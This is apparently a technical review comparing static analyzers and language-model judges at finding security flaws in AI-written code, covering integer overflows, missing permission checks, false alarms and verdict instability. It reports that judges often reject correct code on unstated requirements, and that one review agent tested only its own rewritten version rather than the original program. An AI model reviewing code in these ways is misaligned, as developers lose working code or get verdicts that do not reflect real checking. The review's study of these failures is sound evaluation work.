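The call to `malloc` reserves memory, and an integer usually takes four bytes. If the program calculates the size in 32 bits, the largest result it can store is 2³² − 1, and anything bigger starts again from zero. When n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product 4n should be 2³² + 4, but it wraps around to 4, which is an integer overflow (CWE-190). The program reserves room for one integer and then tries to write more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

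In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found this unguarded multiplication in code from all seven models they tested. Their tool, COBALT, searches for suspicious patterns and then passes a formula to Z3, a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Here, n can be any 32-bit number, and Z3 looks for one where n times the size of an integer wraps around to less than n. It returns 2³⁰ + 1 as an example. If the function first rejected every n above 1,000, and the formula included that limit, no value would satisfy the formula and COBALT would not raise an alert.

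Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL on 90 programs with flaws that Z3 had confirmed, and it flagged none of them. They conclude that dataflow and taint analysis can't detect this kind of overflow. That conclusion is too strong, because CodeQL has a rule for it. GitHub's *Overflow in uncontrolled allocation size* describes the rule, which covers user input that a program multiplies by `sizeof` without an apparent limit. The rule is in the extended query set, which Blain and Noiseux used. Another rule, described in GitHub's *Uncontrolled data in arithmetic expression*, is in the default set.

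Both rules look for a path that starts from uncontrolled data, and `read_ints` has no such path because `n` is a parameter and the code that would supply it isn't there. CodeQL might well have raised an alert if the program had included a caller that took `n` from a user. One of the prompts in the experiment asked for a function much like `read_ints`. The missing source can't explain every miss, though. Of the 90 programs, 22 were in Python, which doesn't use `malloc`, and the paper doesn't explain separately why CodeQL missed those.

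The solver, Z3, proves that some value of n causes an overflow under 32-bit arithmetic, but not that an attacker can supply that value. On most current computers, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, so the function would correctly request about 4.3 gigabytes when n is 2³⁰ + 1. Blain and Noiseux did trigger memory errors in several of the programs, but they used their own test code to supply the dangerous values. They also founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the tool, so they have an interest in showing that other analyzers fall short.

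### Gaps in an assistant's code

Besides lacking a caller, an assistant's code may not build. Shahid and colleagues found that CodeQL couldn't analyse some of the C and C++ files in their study because the files were empty, contained syntax errors or used unsupported libraries. They still counted these files in the total when calculating the share of a model's files that were vulnerable, which made the model appear safer, as DeepSeek-Coder's empty answers did.

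A filter that treats an absence of alerts as a pass can accept code that the analyzer could not process, so it should report failed analyses separately. Pattern rules are less affected by these failures, and Meta designed the Insecure Code Detector to work on incomplete code that a parser would reject.

Missing imports cause a less visible failure. An assistant that edits part of a file may return only the body of `show_invoice`, without the lines that import `flask` and `sqlite3`. A person can guess that `cursor.execute` sends a command to a database, but CodeQL identifies many sinks by starting from the library and tracing which objects the program gets from it. Without the import, it may not recognise the source or the sink. Bandit's SQL rule would still flag the snippet, because it contains the suspicious string.

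Even when a program is complete, CodeQL can't follow data through a library function whose source code is unavailable, so it relies on written descriptions of which functions accept untrusted data, pass it on or do something dangerous with it. In one public bug report to GitHub, a user described an SQL flaw that Bandit found and CodeQL missed. A maintainer replied that this was at least partly because CodeQL had no description of DataFrames, the tables in the Pandas data library. The maintainer guessed that Bandit flags anything resembling SQL injection, which gives more results but probably more false alarms.

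Teams can add the missing descriptions themselves. GitHub's CodeQL documentation shows how to do this for `invoke`, a Python package that runs operating-system commands. A short entry names the package, the function and the argument that would be dangerous for a user to control. But somebody has to notice the gap first, and an assistant may choose a library that nobody on the team has used.

Descriptions written for all programs can also be wrong for a particular one. Research by Alecci and colleagues, cited by Lunghi and colleagues, found this problem in FlowDroid, a mature taint analyzer. Its fixed lists of sources and sinks caused both false alarms and misses because they did not reflect each application's purpose.

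### The advantages of written rules

A static analyzer gives the same results each time it runs on the same code. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) screened 1,355 Python programs with Bandit and Semgrep, then gave the programs without alerts to a language-model reviewer. Unlike the analyzers' results, the reviewer's answers could vary between runs, even with settings chosen to minimise randomness. The researchers therefore ran the reviewer five times on each program and kept only the findings that appeared in at least three runs.

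Because a static analyzer's results are repeatable, researchers can test whether a code change removed an alert. Lunghi and colleagues kept the rules fixed by using a frozen copy of 225 Semgrep rules. An analyzer's mistakes are also repeatable, so running it again won't find a flaw it missed.

Pattern rules also run fast and take little computation, so they can check every suggestion. Meta reports that in its own systems, CodeShield's first layer is enough for about 90% of inputs and typically takes under 70 milliseconds. The remaining 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds. These delays add up if a filter runs too often. In Lunghi and colleagues' line-by-line setup, a fast model took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long with the analyzer as without it, partly because the model had to be restarted.

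A developer can trace each alert to a written rule, read what the rule looks for and decide whether it applies. When models removed a network setting that their task required, Lunghi and colleagues traced the problem to one Semgrep rule, `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host`. A team that needs the setting could switch off that rule and keep the other 224.

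## What static analyzers catch and miss in AI-written code

Firouzi and Ghafari ran CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, 39% of which their human reviewers had labelled vulnerable. CodeQL found about a third of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep found about half. Passing either analyzer was only weak evidence that a program was secure, since about 32% of the programs that CodeQL passed and about 30% of those that Semgrep passed were still vulnerable.

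### Results against human labels

The programs are ten answers to each of 108 tasks, and each task targets one weakness from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. The code comes from an earlier study in which GPT-4o criticized its first answer and then revised it. The revision may have removed the most obvious flaws, which would make this code a harder test than an assistant's first draft.

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
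| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 34% | 54% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% |
| False-positive rate (calculated) | 11% | 32% |
| Verdicts that match the human labels (calculated) | 68% | 63% |
| Verdicts that match the human labels (published) | 61% | 65% |

The calculated rows follow from the published recall, precision and prevalence. About 421 programs were vulnerable, so a recall of 34% means CodeQL correctly flagged about 143 of them. If 67% of its flags were correct, it must have flagged about 214 programs, including 71 of the 659 secure ones. CodeQL therefore classified 143 vulnerable programs and 588 secure ones correctly, or 68% of the total.

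Firouzi and Ghafari report 61% instead, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. Their recall and precision fit their statement that CodeQL passed 80% of the programs, so the 61% is the more doubtful figure. A filter that passed every program would also have matched 61% of the labels.

Semgrep found more flaws than CodeQL largely because it flagged twice as many programs. Of the additional flags, about 84 were on vulnerable programs and about 139 were on secure ones. Only 38% were therefore correct, about the rate expected from flagging programs at random.

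The actual false-positive rates may be lower than those in the table, because both analyzers often reported weaknesses other than the targeted one and nobody checked those reports.

One program that both analyzers passed was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. It tested the address with a regular expression but never checked the host name. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` might pass, even though it leads to evil.com, because browsers treat the text before the @ as a username. GPT-4o also often presented this code as secure, and fixed it only when the prompt mentioned risks such as open redirects. A flaw like this is hard for a rule to catch because the rule would have to determine that the program's existing check is inadequate.

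### How precision falls when flaws are rare

Each of these tasks invited a particular flaw, so 39% is probably much higher than the prevalence in a developer's everyday code. Suppose that only 5% of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and that each analyzer keeps the recall and false-positive rate from the test:

| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Secure functions flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
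| CodeQL | 17 of 50 | 102 of 950 | 14% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 50 | 303 of 950 | 8% |

A developer would have to read about seven CodeQL alerts or about twelve Semgrep alerts to find one real flaw. CodeQL would still miss 33 of the 50 vulnerable functions, and Semgrep would miss 23.

These precision figures are probably too low for ordinary code. Even the secure programs in the test had to handle passwords, files, database queries and the like, so many of them would have resembled vulnerable code. Everyday functions give an analyzer less to flag. Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs in this test, but only 8% of the Python functions that ChatGPT wrote for Cotroneo and colleagues. If 5% of those functions were vulnerable and Semgrep caught 54% of them, its precision would still be only about 34%.

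### The overflow flaws in *Broken by Default*

Analyzers did far worse in *Broken by Default*, where six of them together missed 88 of 90 flaws. In their main experiment, Blain and Noiseux gave each of seven models 500 security-critical prompts, 100 for each of five types of weakness. Their tool, COBALT, reported at least one flaw in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, and in 87% of those written for prompts about integer arithmetic. The constraint solver Z3 proved 1,055 of the findings, so the 55.8% also includes many unproven ones.

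Blain and Noiseux compared the tools on an earlier, smaller set of 250 programs, and Z3 had confirmed a flaw in 90 of them. They ran Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL, Cppcheck, FlawFinder and the Clang Static Analyzer. The six tools flagged 19 programs in total, including only two of the 90. Semgrep flagged those two for using `strcat`, a C function that joins strings without checking that the result fits, but didn't report the overflow.

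The six tools could not all have checked the same program, because Bandit analyzes only Python, while Cppcheck, FlawFinder and Clang's analyzer are for C and related languages. The phrase "six tools combined" therefore makes the test sound stronger than it was.

The 90 flaws are also a selective sample, because Blain and Noiseux chose them using COBALT, their own company's tool. This guarantees COBALT perfect recall on the sample and excludes any flaw that another tool caught and COBALT missed. As with `read_ints`, Z3's proofs don't establish that an attacker can supply the value that causes the overflow.

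CodeQL has overflow rules, and Clang, one of the tools Blain and Noiseux tested, once had a relevant checker too. From 2011 to 2024, its analyzer included the experimental MallocOverflow, which warned about exactly this code, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` with no limit on n. Both tools are evidence against Blain and Noiseux's conclusion that such analyzers can't detect these flaws.

The checker looked for an allocation size that multiplied a variable by a constant. It then scanned the function for a comparison that might limit the variable, ignoring loop conditions because they are rarely safety checks. The only comparison in `read_ints` is a loop condition, so the checker should have raised an alert, and one of its test cases is almost the same function.

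Clang's developers deleted the `alpha.security.MallocOverflow` checker in August 2024. Nagy (2024), in *[clang] 340be6c*, the note accompanying the change, describes the checker as badly designed and too noisy to be useful. Nagy adds that even a perfect version would have a questionable goal, because it would raise too many false alarms by assuming that every size can overflow unless the code limits it. vabridgers (2024), in *Delete `alpha.security.MallocOverflow`*, a comment on the proposal, reports that developers were disabling the checker because of false alarms.

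COBALT makes the same assumption. It has an advantage when the code contains a limit, because Z3 can calculate whether the limit is low enough, whereas the old Clang checker accepted almost any comparison. But when there is no limit, both tools raise an alert without determining where n comes from. The 88 misses therefore reflect differences in how many false alarms developers will tolerate at least as much as differences in what the tools can detect.

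### Python programs without alerts

Another way to look for missed flaws is to attack the programs that an analyzer has passed. Pourleyli and colleagues screened 1,355 Python programs, of which Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701. A language-model reviewer built on GPT-5.4-nano identified 394 possible flaws in 235 of the other 654. For each possible flaw, an agent using the same model wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated container.

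The agent confirmed 120 of the suggested flaws, in 83 programs. If its verdicts are right, at least 12.7% of the programs without alerts were exploitable. No attack worked on another 208. The rest gave partial or inconclusive results, perhaps sometimes because the container lacked network access or a service the program needed.

This figure is not a miss rate, because the agent never attacked the 419 programs in which the reviewer had suggested nothing, and nobody established how many of the 701 flagged programs were vulnerable. The figure also depends on the mix of programs. RedCode, a benchmark of risky code for testing AI agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed flaws. The agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suggestions on SecurityEval, whose tasks are closer to ordinary requests for code, and 12 of 42 on CyberNative, a collection of deliberately vulnerable programs written by language models.

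The confirmed flaws were concentrated in a few types:

| Weakness | Suggested | Confirmed | Did Bandit or Semgrep report this type in any program? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) | 49 | 27 | Yes |
| Weak random number generator (CWE-338) | 15 | 15 | No |
| Insufficiently random values (CWE-330) | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| Password hash that is too fast (CWE-916) | 14 | 9 | No |
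| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 35 | 7 | Yes |

The perfect scores for random numbers deserve some suspicion. To confirm one of these flaws, the agent often only had to show that the program used an ordinary generator instead of one designed for security. Using an ordinary generator is harmless unless the number protects something, such as a password-reset link. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that the same model suggested the flaws and confirmed them, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. By contrast, the agent confirmed none of the suggested code injection flaws, which would usually be more serious.

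The agent also confirmed six cases of missing authorization (CWE-862). Neither analyzer reported this weakness anywhere in the collection.

Testing by attack is much slower than static analysis. Bandit and Semgrep screened all 1,355 programs in 77 seconds, while the two model-based stages took nearly 29 hours.

### C++ programs that fail when they run

Static alerts can also mislead readers about which code is riskier. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared C++ programs written by people with programs written by three open-weight models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder. The 8,918 programs solve 851 tasks from programming competitions.

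Mahmud and colleagues ran two static analyzers, Cppcheck and clang-tidy, on the code. They also compiled the programs with sanitizers, which add checks that report memory errors and overflows as a program runs. Finally, they used ESBMC, a bounded model checker that searches all possible inputs for one that makes the program misbehave, but only up to a fixed number of loop repetitions.

| Method | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Common findings |
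| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static analysis | 33–46%, depending on the model | 45% | Code-quality problems, such as values that the program never uses |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% of those that compiled | 2.6% of those that compiled | Integer overflow, writing or reading outside a buffer |
| Model checker | 56.9% of those it could decide | 60.1% of those it could decide | Integer overflow, buffer errors, null pointers |

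The static analyzers flagged AI and human code at similar rates, but AI programs were 3.6 times as likely to fail under the sanitizers. Some of that gap arises because the AI programs were more often incorrect. After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for the share of tests each program passed, the AI programs still had about twice the odds of a failure. Cppcheck's alerts correlated mostly with program length, and after the researchers adjusted for length, AI programs had lower odds of an alert than human ones.

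A team that judged this code by its static alerts would have concluded that the models wrote code about as safe as people's. But Cppcheck and clang-tidy look for bugs in general, so analyzers with dedicated security rules might have done better. The programs also have no attacker, since they only read numbers from a competition's judges, so many of the failures are ordinary bugs, though the same kinds of bugs could be vulnerabilities in other software.

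The sanitizers and the model checker rarely flagged the same programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, with only 120 flagged by both. Two of Gemma's programs help explain why.

In one program, a loop runs up to n − 1. ESBMC found that the subtraction overflows if n is the lowest value an integer can hold. No test used that value, so the sanitizers reported nothing. The result has the same weakness as COBALT's, because ESBMC also treats the input as unlimited, and many of its examples use values that the competition's rules exclude.

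The other program counts the steps in a loop, and for large inputs the counter overflows after more than two billion steps. The sanitizers caught the overflow in three of eight tests. ESBMC checked only ten repetitions of each loop and reported the program as safe. Cppcheck raised no alerts for either program.

### Disagreement between analyzers

Results also depend on the choice of analyzer. Shahid and colleagues ran CodeQL, Snyk Code (a commercial tool) and Meta's CodeShield on the same C and C++ programs. Across the 20 sets of programs, CodeQL reported 38 types of weakness, Snyk Code reported 13 and CodeShield reported three. No CWE number was on all three lists. In one set of 82 files written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, CodeQL found 28 vulnerable files and Snyk Code found none.

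The tools disagree less about the code itself than it appears from these numbers. Most of CodeQL's alerts on the Gemini files were for ignored return values (CWE-252), which Snyk Code didn't report for any model. Ignoring a return value can cause problems, but many teams wouldn't call it a vulnerability on its own.

The tools also give similar flaws different CWE numbers. When a program wrote outside a block of memory, CodeQL usually reported CWE-120 and CWE-787, while Snyk Code's most common label was CWE-122 and CodeShield's was CWE-119. Comparing the tools' findings by CWE number therefore counts these as separate flaws.

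CodeQL and Snyk Code both reported path traversal (CWE-23) in code by Mistral and Llama 2. The published overlap of three types between the two tools appears to leave it out, apparently because CodeQL's results write the number as CWE-023.

CodeQL flagged 28 files of Gemini's code as vulnerable and Snyk Code flagged none, so a team that replaced CodeQL with Snyk Code would have seen its count fall to zero without any change to the code. This difference shows how much the count can depend on an analyzer's coverage. Shahid and colleagues had no human labels, so their results can't show how many of the 28 files an attacker could exploit.

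### Which misses new rules could fix

New rules could catch some of the flaws that these studies found. To detect weak password hashing, a rule can look for code that passes a password to a fast hash function, although it may have to guess from a variable's name that the value is a password. Calls to ordinary random number generators are even easier to find, and Bandit already reports some of them under CWE-330, but it's much harder for a rule to tell whether the number is used as a login token or as a dice roll in a game.

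A rule for unguarded memory allocations already existed, and developers rejected it. Nagy recommends a narrower checker, TaintedAlloc, which reports an allocation size only if it comes from an untrusted source. This should cause fewer false alarms, but the checker will miss a function like `read_ints` when its caller isn't in the analyzed code. Rerunning the analyzer once the assistant's function is part of the whole project would help, and wouldn't need a new rule. The models that wrote these overflows could often recognise them when Blain and Noiseux asked for a review.

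Faulty checks are harder to catch. A rule requiring any redirect to compare the parsed host name with a list of permitted ones would catch the example.com flaw. But it would also flag programs that validate the address safely in some other way, and would miss a faulty check on a file path or an uploaded image. Each kind of check needs its own rule, which is usually written after somebody has noticed the mistake.

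Some flaws depend on quantities that a rule can't easily work out. To find the overflowing counter in Gemma's program, an analyzer would need to know roughly how many times the loop runs for a given input. Excessive use of memory or computing time is also hard to define in a rule, because the acceptable amount depends on the application. An analyzer's developers can't choose one limit for everybody, though a team can choose its own and enforce it with a rule.

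Missing authorization is the clearest example of a vulnerability that an analyzer's general rules can't catch. Unless a framework gives permission checks a standard form, someone on the team has to specify who should have access.

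## How a language-model judge reviews code

To find a missing permission check, a language-model judge has to infer from the code who should have access to a resource, then look for a check that enforces that restriction. Whether the inference is right depends largely on how much of the project the judge can read.

### Reviewing the invoice page

Suppose a developer gives a judge the version of the invoice page with a parameterized query but no ownership check. The code contains clues to the remaining flaw. The page requires a login, so the application distinguishes between users, and invoices usually concern a particular customer. But the query selects an invoice by its number alone, and the function never compares the invoice's owner with the current user.

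A judge's report of a missing ownership check on this evidence relies on two assumptions. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) discusses both for a nearly identical page. The first is that each invoice belongs to a single account. The same code would be correct in an application where all users share the invoices, such as an internal tool for a company's accountants. The second is that no other code already limits users to their own invoices. For example, Flask can run a function before every request, and a project could put the ownership check there.

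### From a snippet to a whole repository

A judge that sees only the function has to guess on both points. A judge that reviews a pull request often sees a diff, which lists the lines a change adds or removes, sometimes with a little surrounding code. Reviewing a diff is fast and would reveal a deleted ownership check. But if the change adds the invoice page, the diff won't show whether existing code protects it.

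A judge with access to the whole repository usually works as an agent. It calls a tool to read a file or search the code, uses the result to choose what to look at next, and repeats this until it reports its findings. For the invoice page, it could check whether the `invoices` table has an owner column and how other pages select invoices. If it can also run the application, it could log in as one test user and request another user's invoice.

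OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in code review for bugs of all kinds, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the repository and run code than when it saw only the diff.

An agent with access to the code may still not read the right parts. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws in web applications with a median of 220 routes (the addresses an application responds to). An agent that could explore freely found 3 of the flaws, while their tool ABSENTIA found 19 using the same model.

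ABSENTIA first has an agent work out how the application controls who can see which records. It then maps each route to the code that handles it, including any permission checks and database queries. Finally, an agent takes the routes one at a time, lists what each should guarantee, and tries to construct a request that would break the guarantee. For the invoice page, the guarantee might be that users can read only their own account's invoices, and the request would use an invoice number from another account. Duarte and colleagues attribute the extra detections to covering every route. Listing the guarantees before trying to break them cut reports by a third without losing any of the known flaws.

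An agent can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a small test in which a commercial agent reviewed seven malicious pull requests twice each, with full access to the repository. In three of them, finding the flaw required comparing the change with code that played an equivalent role elsewhere in the project. The agent blocked the change in four of the six reviews of these pull requests but never identified the flaw. A pass-or-block score would count those four reviews as successes, even though a developer who fixed the reported problems would leave the flaw in place.

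An agent that can run code does not necessarily use it to test its suspicions. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed 300 short programs and judged whether each met its written requirement. The task tested correctness, not security. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so it never confirmed that the original was wrong. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones.

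### What the prompt asks for

The simplest prompt asks only for a yes or no answer on whether the code contains a vulnerability. Longer prompts ask for the type of flaw, its location, its consequences and a fix, so that a developer or an assistant can act on the answer.

The prompt also affects how strict the judge is. Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. With more inclusive instructions, the judge caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. OpenAI accepted lower recall, reasoning that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. *RealVuln* argues for prioritizing recall, even if that means more false alarms.

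Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can limit how much. In OpenAI's tests, a small amount of reasoning was enough to find a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues found that additional reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

Another option is to train a model specifically for security review. In *SecureReviewer*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models on about 4,000 GitHub review comments that GPT-4o had rewritten into a standard form. Each trained model reads a diff and either outputs "No Issue" or names the type of problem, describes it, explains its impact and suggests a fix. During training, words that named the type of problem counted six times as much as ordinary words, and names of variables and functions that the comment referred to counted three times as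 much.

The best version had an F1 of about 72% on the researchers' own test, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The score measures whether the model chose the right category out of eight, and some categories, such as exception handling, include many problems that aren't vulnerabilities. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only 38 of its 300 changes had no issue.

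### Turning an answer into a block

If a filter blocks code whenever the judge labels it vulnerable, a team can adjust the strictness only by changing the prompt. If the judge rates the severity of each finding, the team can block only the serious ones. But severity describes how much harm a flaw would do if it were real, so the filter also needs to account for how likely the finding is to be correct.

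Trębacz and colleagues combine the two in a formula for the value of reporting a finding:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the cost that a correct finding saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

A severe flaw is worth reporting on much weaker evidence than a minor one, because catching it saves more time. Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and a correct finding saves an hour. The judge should then report any finding with more than a 23% chance of being correct. If a correct finding saves ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2.5%.

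One way to estimate a judge's confidence in a finding is to run the judge several times and count how often the finding appears, as Pourleyli and colleagues did. The table shows how their three-of-five rule and two alternatives work if the runs are independent.

| Chance that a single run reports the finding | Reported in at least 1 of 5 runs | Reported in at least 3 of 5 runs | Reported in all 5 runs |
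| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Over 99% | 94% | 33% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | Under 1% |

Keeping only the findings that appear in at least three of five runs removes most occasional false alarms, but it also removes most of the real flaws that the judge rarely flags. It can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

In the position paper *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) suggests having several independent agents, potentially based on different models, review code and approving it only when they all agree. This rule is stricter than relying on a single reviewer. If three reviewers each wrongly rejected 10% of secure code, and their mistakes were independent, requiring all three to approve would block about 27% of it. Monperrus also proposes training reviewers to abstain when they are unsure, so that a person can decide.

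A filter can also use the model's probabilities directly. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model is asked whether code is vulnerable and gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and "No" 60%, it will usually answer no. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two gives a score of 0.33, and a cautious team could block all code that scores above 0.2.

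### SPLASH, a score for every line

*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to score each part of a program. The finished program is given to a model, the auditor, under two prompts. One asks for a security review and the other for a review of readability and style. Both ask the auditor to return the code, unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The method treats the original program as the auditor's reply and calculates how probable each of its tokens would be under each prompt, so the auditor doesn't write a reply itself.

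The difference for each token is its *audit pressure*:

audit pressure = log p(token under the style review) − log p(token under the security review)

The method measures how unlikely the auditor is to copy the token under the security prompt, then subtracts the same measure under the style prompt. The result is positive when the auditor is less likely to copy the token during a security review than during a style review. The subtraction removes objections unrelated to security, such as objections about layout.

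One program in the study passes a user's text to `eval`, which runs it as code. Under the security prompt, the auditor gave a 74% probability to `(ast` as the text after `eval`, the start of a safer way to handle the input. The program's own next token had a probability below 1% under the security prompt and 51% under the style prompt, so its audit pressure is more than ln(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. A missing check has no tokens of its own, so the pressure appears on the following line, where the auditor would have started to insert the check.

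SPLASH scores each statement by adding up the positive values within it. The statement with the highest score is the most likely location of a flaw, and its score is also the score for the whole program. Adding up the scores of all statements would penalize long programs, which are often the secure ones because they contain more checks. Text accompanying the code can sway a judge's verdict, so the researchers remove all comments before scoring.

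Rahman and colleagues tested how well they could use the score to pick a secure program from six that one model had written for the same task. They used an open-weight auditor with 32 billion parameters and counted only sets with at least one secure and one insecure working program. The program with the lowest score was secure 74.3% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. But the auditor's probability of answering yes when asked whether the code had a vulnerability worked just as well on its own (74.2%), so the subtraction didn't help to choose a program.

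SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. The labels for this test relied on static analyzers, so they probably left out many flaws caused by missing checks. On a smaller sample, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol located flaws more accurately than SPLASH (70% against 54%). Rahman and colleagues report that SPLASH chose secure code more often than this judge (77% against 68%), but they compared only 120 sets of programs, and the confidence intervals overlap.

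SPLASH works best for comparing several answers to one request, and it doesn't provide a good general threshold for blocking code. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote the program explained only 6%, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. At a threshold that flagged 12% of secure programs, SPLASH flagged only 32% of insecure ones.

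### Correct code that judges reject

A prompt that asks for more explanation can make a judge reject more correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. Their study, like Farrag's, concerns correctness, not security. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict. The rate rose to 58.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and to 73.2% when it asked for a fix as well. Meanwhile, the share of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

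The size of the effect varied between models. On the same benchmark, asking for an explanation but not a fix slightly reduced false rejections for two of the five models.

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. About 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, and 14% relied on an unstated requirement. Reliance on unstated requirements is especially relevant to missing permission checks. A judge has to assume an unwritten rule to find the flaw in the invoice page, and the same assumption would lead it to wrongly reject the page in an application where everyone may read every invoice.

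In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that the problem was much smaller. Farrag also checked the benchmark's labels and found many errors. For one set of programs, the original code defined the tests but never ran them. After an initial audit, Farrag found another 79 supposedly correct programs that failed on valid inputs. The table shows the share of "correct" programs that models rejected.

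| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and Chen, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag, labels after further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones, but Farrag couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effects of other changes in the setup. The last two rows also include Java programs. The value in the final row may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for further defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

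The longer prompt still increased false rejections, but the fixes it produces may justify them. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, either prompt would catch 9.9 of them on average at the rates in the final row. Farrag estimates that asking for an explanation and a fix would add about two false alarms and provide 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. An automatic gate that uses only the verdict would have the extra false alarms without using the fixes.

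A judge's explanation doesn't always match its verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each model's explanations with its verdicts, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of them, GPT-4o had rejected the program even though its explanation suggested that the code was correct.

### Verdicts that change between runs

An agent that reviews the same code twice can reach different verdicts, although Monperrus describes such reviews as deterministic. In the security paper *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, the verdict changed between two runs in up to 25% of 44 pull requests. A developer could sometimes get a blocked change approved just by submitting it again.

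Verdicts on short programs are more stable. In Farrag's correctness study, 88 of 3,341 repeated requests (2.6%) produced a different verdict. False alarms changed more often. Of 167 initial rejections of correct programs, 28 (17%) became acceptances on the second attempt. A second run could therefore remove some false alarms, but a team would also need to measure how many real flaws it stopped flagging.

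Both the verdict and the list of findings can vary. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security benchmark from a company that sells a static analyzer, notes that a model may stop after reporting one example of a repeated flaw. A developer who fixes that example and runs the review again may get a new finding in unchanged code.

Teams can make verdicts more repeatable by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) set it to zero for a judge that assessed correctness. The judge gave the same verdict on 1,276 of 1,280 repeated requests.

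### Broken code that a judge accepts

Those repeatable verdicts could still be badly wrong. Fetanat inserted one extra bracket into each of 13,404 Python programs, so Python could not run them. The judge accepted 84.1% of the programs before the change and still accepted 60.2% after it. It had a reference solution to compare them with, but it could answer only with a 1 or a 0.

The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, so a current one might do better. The result suggests that a judge can approve code that looks broadly right without checking every character. The study didn't test security, but insecure code can differ from secure code by a similarly small detail, such as one missing condition in a database query.

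Fetanat designed this test after two models began producing code with invalid syntax on more than 60% of attempts. Their scores from the judge had fallen by only about three percentage points, partly because a task counted as solved if the judge approved any of 32 attempts. Python's parser detects every such error without running the program, so a filter should check the syntax before it calls a judge.

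## How accurate judges are beside static analyzers

In tests on code with known flaws, the best judge usually finds more of the flaws than the best static analyzer, sometimes several times as many. But false alarms are a serious problem for judges, even with recent models. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 94% of vulnerable functions, but also 54% of the same functions after developers had fixed them.

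### Ten small projects

Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, ran three analyzers and three models on ten C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, command injection, hard-coded secrets, weak encryption and outdated libraries. Each model received a whole project in one prompt and returned a list of findings, which the researchers checked against the known flaws. The table gives the total counts across the ten projects.

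| Filter | Findings | Correct | Precision | Recall | Time per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% | 30–64 seconds |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% | 186–213 seconds |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% | 14–29 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% | 4–18 seconds |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% | 10–67 seconds |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% | 6–30 seconds |

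GPT-4.1 found 55 of the flaws, compared with 42 for the best analyzer, Snyk Code, and the two were equally precise. SonarQube and CodeQL missed most of the flaws, but their alerts were more often correct.

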